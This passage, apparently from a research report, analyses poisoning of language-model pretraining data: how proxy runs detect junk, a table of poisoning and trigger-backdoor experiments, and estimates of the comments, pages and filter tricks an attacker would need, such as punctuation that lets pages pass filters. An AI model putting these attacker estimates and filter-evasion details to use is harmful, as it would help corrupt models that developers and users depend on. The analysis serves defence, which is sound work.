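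The number of runs needed rises so quickly because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Cutting the share of junk to a tenth makes the difference about ten times smaller, so the developer needs about 100 times as many runs.

The seed noise is also uncertain, because five runs give only a loose estimate of its standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0078. By the second formula, detecting 1% junk would then take between about 50 and 1,200 runs.

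Noise also varies between set-ups. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on a dataset of 200 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) gives 0.0002 to 0.0032 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, depending on the batch size and other settings. Each of those estimates comes from only three runs. A developer would need to measure the noise in its own set-up before deciding how many runs it needs.

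Benchmark scores are often noisier than loss. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores from identical 1-billion-parameter runs could have a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tests. With a two-point standard deviation, detecting a one-point drop would take 16 × (2/1)², or 64 runs on each dataset.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate this noise with less compute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initial parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. Tests whose scores varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run, so a developer can get a rough idea of which tests are noisy without repeating the run. Averaging scores over those checkpoints also made comparisons between datasets slightly more reliable.

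Computing power isn't necessarily the main obstacle for a large company. Training the 50-million-parameter model 280 times, 140 times on each dataset, would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about a millionth of the number used in the largest pretraining runs, according to the estimate Mohri and colleagues cite.

The larger problem is that the comparison needs a clean copy of the same data. A developer who could make one would already know which pages to remove. In practice, developers can compare the full mix with one that leaves out a single source, but this also removes that source's good text. A source with a little poison could still improve the model overall, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the poison.

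### Testing one suspect source alone

A proxy run is much more sensitive if the suspect text makes up most of its data. Suppose one source supplies 1% of a training mix and half of that source is inert junk, so the junk is 0.5% of the whole mix. By the second formula, it would raise the small model's loss by about 0.00045, and detecting this increase would take about 570 runs per dataset.

If the developer trains the small model only on that source, half of the data is junk and the loss rises by about 0.069. The difference is about 150 times larger, so the number of runs needed falls by a factor of more than 20,000. One run on each dataset would be enough in theory, though a careful developer would do a few.

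Few suspicious websites have 6 billion tokens of text, and repeating a small source many times could itself do harm. The developer could instead mix the suspect source with trusted text. If the suspect source made up 20% of the test data and half of that source was junk, the junk would be 10% of the total, which takes about two runs per dataset to detect.

The result also depends on which sources are compared. A good source of legal documents might give a worse loss on general web text than a mediocre source of news articles, because its subject is different. The developer should therefore compare a suspect source with a trusted one of the same kind, or compare different parts of the same source.

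Penedo and colleagues found that deduplication had kept the worse part of a 2013 Common Crawl snapshot by testing that snapshot on its own. The problem would have been much harder to see in a mixture of 96 crawls. The same kind of test could show whether one crawl contains an unusual amount of junk.

Testing many sources produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a developer who tests 96 clean crawls should expect about five to look different by chance, including two or three that look worse. Retesting those crawls with new seeds would clear most of them.

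Testing a source in isolation is less effective at exposing fluent false text. A page with one wrong number still teaches a model grammar, vocabulary and many true facts, so a source full of such pages might give a normal held-out loss. The developer would also need to test the model on facts or programming tasks related to the source.

### Why small models can mislead in both directions

Experiments by Mohri and colleagues showed that gibberish harms small models more than large ones, so a proxy run can raise a false alarm. A developer who used only a very small model might discard a whole crawl, including its useful pages, because of junk that a large model could handle.

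Small proxy runs can also fail to reveal damage that would matter in a large model, because a small model may store too little knowledge for the poison to make it worse. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that models can store two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model with 50 million parameters can store less than 1% as much as one with 7 billion. If the small model wouldn't learn a rare fact even from clean data, poisoning that fact won't change its score.

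Difficult skills have the same problem. Heineman and colleagues used the *DataDecide* models to check how often a 150-million-parameter model ranked two datasets in the same order as a 1-billion-parameter model. They scored each test first by correct answers, as is usual, and then by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| Test | What it covers | Same order, using correct answers | Same order, using probability |
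|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | Harder mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The small models solved so few mathematics problems that the usual scores were no better than guessing. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer is more informative, because it can change even when the model still gets the answer wrong. So it should also be a more sensitive way to look for poisoned facts or faulty code.

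The improvement for mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because Heineman and colleagues also judged the larger models by probability. When Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which dataset would make the larger model solve more math problems, the predictions were little better than chance with either measure.

Proxy runs can also easily miss repeated poison because they usually train on a small sample of the data. If a page appears 500 times in the full dataset and the developer samples one document in a thousand, the page will probably appear in the sample once or not at all. The small model then trains without the repetition that could harm the large one. Including all the copies wouldn't fully solve this, since Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most harmful number of repeats changes with model size. Small runs may also fail to predict spikes, which the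 OLMo 2 team saw more often in larger models.

Training proxies of several sizes might help separate these cases. Harm from gibberish should shrink as the models grow, while harm to rare facts should appear only once the models are large enough to learn those facts. However, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none predicted the better dataset more reliably than experiments at a single size with the same computing power. They compared ordinary datasets, so it isn't clear whether poisoned ones would follow a more regular pattern.

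## How much poison would matter, and what it would cost

Developers can't easily detect a small amount of poison in their training data, so it matters how much harm a small amount would do. No experiment has measured this for a model as large as the ones leading companies sell. But existing experiments show which kinds of bad text do general harm, and a standard formula gives a rough estimate of the harm from text that merely takes up space.

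### The experiments side by side

The table covers experiments that trained models from scratch, plus Poison Fountain's code, which apparently nobody has trained a model on.

| Bad text | Poison rate | Parameters | Measured harm | Do filters stop it? | Do tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens in separate passages | 5–20% | 124–774 million | Loss 0.2–1% higher | Mostly | Yes, at these rates |
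| Random tokens scattered through real documents | 5% and up | 480 million–5.2 billion | Some runs failed | Not tested | Yes, the loss jumps |
| Documents with half their tokens random | 10–50% of documents | One small model | Loss 0.2–7% higher | Not tested | Yes, at these rates |
| Pages with shuffled words | Up to 89% | 15 million–1 billion | Lasting harm only in the smallest model | Not tested | Small models exaggerate the harm |
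| Repeated passages | 10% | 34–800 million | Loss 1–10% higher | Yes, if the copies are nearly identical | Yes |
| Useless biographies | 87.5% | Small models | Up to 20 times less useful knowledge | Not tested | Yes, by testing recall |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016–0.1% | 600 million–13 billion | Gibberish on command, no clear general harm | Rewriting removes nearly all of it | Only with the trigger |
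| Claims favouring a brand | 0.001–0.1% | 65 million–1.3 billion | Preference up 3–21 points before tuning | Mostly: 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, against 7.2% with ordinary ones | Only with questions about the brands |
| Medical misinformation | 0.001% | – | 4.8% more harmful answers, benchmarks unchanged | Not tested | Only with medical questions |
| Poison Fountain's code | – | None trained | Unknown | No, 93.6% passed | Unknown |

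The results mostly agree where they overlap. Clear damage to general quality appeared only when poison made up at least 3% of the data, and the 3% result came from one of the experiments with repeated text. At 0.1% or less, models learned particular behaviours or claims, but researchers who also checked general ability found no clear change.

Deduplication removes identical copies, which did some of the worst damage relative to their share of the data. Fluent errors get through the filters much more easily, but nobody has measured how much general harm they do in pretraining.

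The fairest comparison is at 10%, where repeated passages generally did more damage than partly random documents.

Most other comparisons don't work because the experiments had different designs. Subramanyam and colleagues fixed the length of training, so every corrupted document replaced a good one. Mohri and colleagues kept all the good text, added junk to it and trained for as long as that helped. The second design doesn't show the harm from wasted training steps, so junk predictably looked less harmful. The experiments also measured different outcomes. A 20-point shift in preference between two car brands, for example, can't be converted into a rise in loss.

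Halder and colleagues came closest to measuring general harm at a range of poison rates. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens. But every poisoned document was a chat in which the user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times, followed by gibberish or a passage in French. That character could act as a trigger, so the models may have learned to produce the bad text only when the character appeared. The same amount of poison without a trigger might do more harm.

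The fitted exponent was higher for larger models, so the harm to them falls faster as the poison rate drops. This is mildly reassuring about low rates, but Halder and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold at very low ones.

### The cost of text that teaches nothing

The easiest poison to price is inert junk, and the usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a 2022 model:

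L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

If junk replaces a share a of the useful tokens, only (1 − a) × D useful tokens remain. The last term becomes:

B/((1 − a) × D)^q ≈ B/D^q × (1 + a × q)

The loss therefore rises by about a × q × B/D^q.

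Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the law. They found that the 2022 fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants are B = 2,085 and q = 0.3658, compared with 410.7 and 0.2849 in the original. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives 2,144 and 0.3672, which are so close to the 2024 constants that they are probably not independent evidence.

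The table applies all three to a run of 20 trillion tokens, a realistic size given that JD.com trained *JoyAI-LLM Flash* on 20.7 trillion. The last row uses the second formula from Ajroldi and colleagues for a model with 100 billion parameters.

| Constants | Rise in loss with 0.1% junk | With 1% junk | With 10% junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, original | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 2024, refitted | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
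| January 2026 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 2026, Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

With the 2024 constants, for example, B/D^q is 0.0284, so 1% junk raises the loss by 0.01 × 0.3658 × 0.0284, or about 0.0001. This is tiny compared with the total loss of a 100-billion-parameter model, which would be about 1.9.

These numbers are rough because the 2022 runs used at most 500 billion tokens, a fortieth of the amount here. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the data used to fit it. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports average errors of 2.5% and 5.2% in the law's predictions for the largest runs in two collections. An error of 2.5% would be about 0.05 here, hundreds of times the effect of 1% junk.

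Much of that error should cancel, because it affects the predictions for clean and poisoned data in the same way. A more serious problem is that the Chinchilla law assumes extra text helps small and large models equally. Videau and colleagues found that larger models benefit more, so losing text should harm them more. The formula in the last row allows for this, which may be why its estimates are two to four times higher.

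Lost computing time is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on any of these constants. If 1% of the tokens in a 100-day run are inert junk, the developer loses about one day. At 0.1%, the loss is about two and a half hours, and at 10% it is ten days.

A day of a very large run is still a lot of computing. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so 1% of such a run is about 5 × 10²⁴. That is about 160 times the computing used for Pluralis-8B, a model that volunteers helped train over the internet. According to *Agora* (2026), the Pluralis-8B run took 40 days and processed 500 billion tokens.

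Treating junk documents as if they were simply missing may slightly overstate the harm they do. In Subramanyam and colleagues' main results, corrupting a document does about as much harm as removing it. But on a separate set of unseen text, their fit implies that corrupting 10% of documents is like losing about 9% of them, and for a translation model, about 7%.

### How much text an attacker would have to supply

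In a training run of 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 20 billion tokens, or 80 gigabytes of text at about four characters per token. Software can easily generate that much text, but getting it into the training data is much harder.

The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. An attacker would therefore need 400 million comments to survive curation. At a survival rate of 4%, the number to post is:

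20 billion / (50 × 0.04) = 10 billion comments

Posting that many in a year would take more than 300 comments a second, and the estimate assumes that moderators delete none of them.

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's snapshot contains 2.14 billion pages. If 3.4% of them accept comments, the attacker could post on about 73 million pages and would need about 137 comments on each. That would add nearly 7,000 tokens to each of those pages, so the filters would mostly be scoring the comments instead of the article. The 4% survival rate probably wouldn't apply, because it comes from short additions to existing pages.

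An attacker might need fewer comments if each one stays online for several crawls. About two thirds of the addresses in the August snapshot had appeared in an earlier one. If a developer deduplicates each snapshot separately, as Penedo and colleagues did, the same comment could enter the training data many times. A billion comments would be enough if each appeared ten times.

However, an attacker can't change snapshots that Common Crawl has already saved. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens come from 96 snapshots, an average of 156 billion each. If all 20 billion poisoned tokens came from one new snapshot of that size, they would make up 13% of its filtered text. Spread over the next 12 snapshots, they would be about 1% of each.

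An attacker who publishes whole pages needs fewer placements than one who posts comments. At 1,000 tokens per page, 20 million pages would have to survive filtering. FineWeb's filters passed 13% of Poison Fountain's prose, so an attacker with similar text would need about 150 million pages in the crawl. The August snapshot averages 65 pages per registered domain. At that rate, the attacker would need over two million domains, which would be expensive even at a few dollars each. A few large, well-linked sites might supply more pages each, but they would also be easy to block.

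Small formatting changes could reduce these numbers considerably. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate of one crawler trap's pages from 16.4% to 91.9%. At the higher rate, the attacker would need about 22 million pages. The same study found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from the three sources that Reddit users disclosed, about one for every 35,000 the attacker would need.

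### Why harmful text could need less

Text does more harm than inert junk if learning it makes the model worse at something else. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that 10% repeated text wasted between 19% and a third of the computing power, about two to three times as much as inert junk would waste at the same rate.

There is also a rough upper limit. Training tries to lower the average loss over all the text, so a fully trained model should get worse at clean text only if it gains at least as much on the poison. Suppose that a clean model's loss on the poison is 2, as it might be for fluent prose. The most the model can gain on each poisoned token is then 2, so the loss on clean text can rise by at most:

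2 × a/(1 − a)

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.002. With the 2024 constants, that is roughly 200 times the estimate for inert junk and would be as bad as losing about 17% of the training text, or about 10% with the 2022 constants. So 0.1% poison could in principle waste from a couple of hours to more than two weeks of a 100-day run.

Some experiments have come close to this limit. At 10% poison, the limit is a 0.22 increase in loss, and repeated text in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment raised the loss by about 0.2. But deduplication would remove that text because it was identical every time. There's no evidence that varied, fluent text can do nearly as much damage per token.

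False text can also harm a model while barely raising its average loss. An attacker could do this with far less than 0.1% poison, but the harm would be limited to the subjects in the poisoned text.

Nobody has published a measurement for a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable. The largest model in the comparison table has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²² operations. The largest pretraining runs use about 25,000 times as many operations.

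A proper test would also need at least one clean run for comparison, and probably many. The lowest seed noise that any earlier study reported was 0.0002. Even at that level, detecting a difference of 0.0001 would take 64 runs on each dataset. A company could test much higher poison rates with fewer runs, but it would have to guess how the harm changes at lower rates.

### What a developer could do about it

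The cost of a repair depends mostly on when the developer finds the poison. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical 100-day training run on 20 trillion tokens, or 200 billion tokens a day.

| Response | Delay | What the developer doesn't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one snapshot before training | Little or none | About 0.8% of the text |
| Drop a source of junk on day 30 and carry on | None | 0.3 days of computing, if the source was 1% of the data |
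| Go back ten days to a clean checkpoint | 10 days | 10 days of computing |
| Start again on day 30 | 30 days | 30 days of computing |
| Add a corrective stage of 100 billion tokens | Half a day | Whatever the correction fails to repair |
| Start again on day 100 | 100 days | 100 days of computing |

These delays don't include the time it takes to find the poison and work out where it came from, which could easily be longer than the repair.

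Before training starts, a developer can drop a whole snapshot with little harm to the model. Even if the developer doesn't replace it, losing 0.8% of the text hurts the model slightly less than leaving in 1% inert junk. This is a good option when one crawl looks suspicious and nobody can tell which pages are bad.

A developer could also go back to older crawls. Mohri and colleagues' copy of Common Crawl contains 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text from before 2023. Simple filters like those behind RefinedWeb kept 13% of their sample. At that rate, the full copy would yield about 31 trillion tokens, including duplicates, so old crawls could supply much of the data for a large training run. They would lack recent knowledge, such as news and information about new software versions, which the developer would have to get from other sources.

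Returning to a checkpoint takes very little time. JD.com reports that it could resume training in less than a minute, and *K2-Horizon* reports saving a checkpoint every 250 steps. The main expense is repeating the training that came after the checkpoint. Going back works well if the poison entered at a known point. If the poison is spread evenly through the data, every checkpoint contains some of its effects, and the only way to remove them completely is to restart training from the beginning.

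Restarting a training run because of inert junk rarely makes sense. If a developer discovers on day 30 of training that 1% of the data is worthless, the junk has wasted about a third of a day, and restarting would throw away 30 days of training to recover it. The developer should remove the source and continue, unless there is evidence that the text does much more damage than inert junk would.

Poison in a later stage may be easier to undo. JoyAI-LLM Flash had four stages of pretraining, so its developers could go back to the end of an earlier stage instead of starting over. Synthetic text also made up more than 60% of the third stage, so less of that stage's data could come from poisoned web pages.

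Training a finished model further on good text is much faster than starting again. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an additional stage of about 100 billion tokens that took a week on 64 processors. At the speed of the 100-day run, the same stage would take half a day.

However, the correction may be incomplete, as Hernandez and colleagues found with repeated text and Tian and Rizoiu found with false facts. The developer also has to know what needs correcting.

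Full retraining is the most expensive response, and a developer would probably choose it only for serious damage. The developer could keep offering an older model in the meantime, or fix the data in time for the next model, in which case the attack mostly causes a delay. If nobody notices the poison, there is no delay, but users get a slightly worse model for as long as it remains in service.

### Who is more exposed

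Graf and colleagues point out that developers working in languages with little web text are more exposed, because an attacker can fill a larger share of the available text. If a language has 10 billion usable tokens, a 0.1% share is 10 million tokens, or 10,000 pages. The same share of a 20-trillion-token training run is 20 million pages.

The same share of junk also does more damage in a small dataset, because each lost token matters more. If the 2024 constants applied, 1% inert junk would raise the loss of a model trained on those 10 billion tokens by about 0.0017, 16 times as much as in the larger run. In a multilingual model, training on other languages might offset some of this damage.

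The damage is also harder to repair when text is scarce. A developer with 20 trillion tokens of English can discard a suspicious source with little effect, but one with 10 billion tokens may have nothing to replace it with, and stricter filters would leave even less text.

Small organisations are similarly limited by computing power. If a developer has budgeted for only one training run, a serious problem on the last day could end the project, while a large company could afford to try again.

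Developers who publish their data and tools may also be easier to attack, because anyone can test a page against their filters before posting it. It isn't clear how much this helps attackers. Graf and colleagues gained little by revising their comments against public filters, but the crawler trap's pages needed only full stops to pass, so an attacker who controls the whole page may gain much more from seeing the filters.
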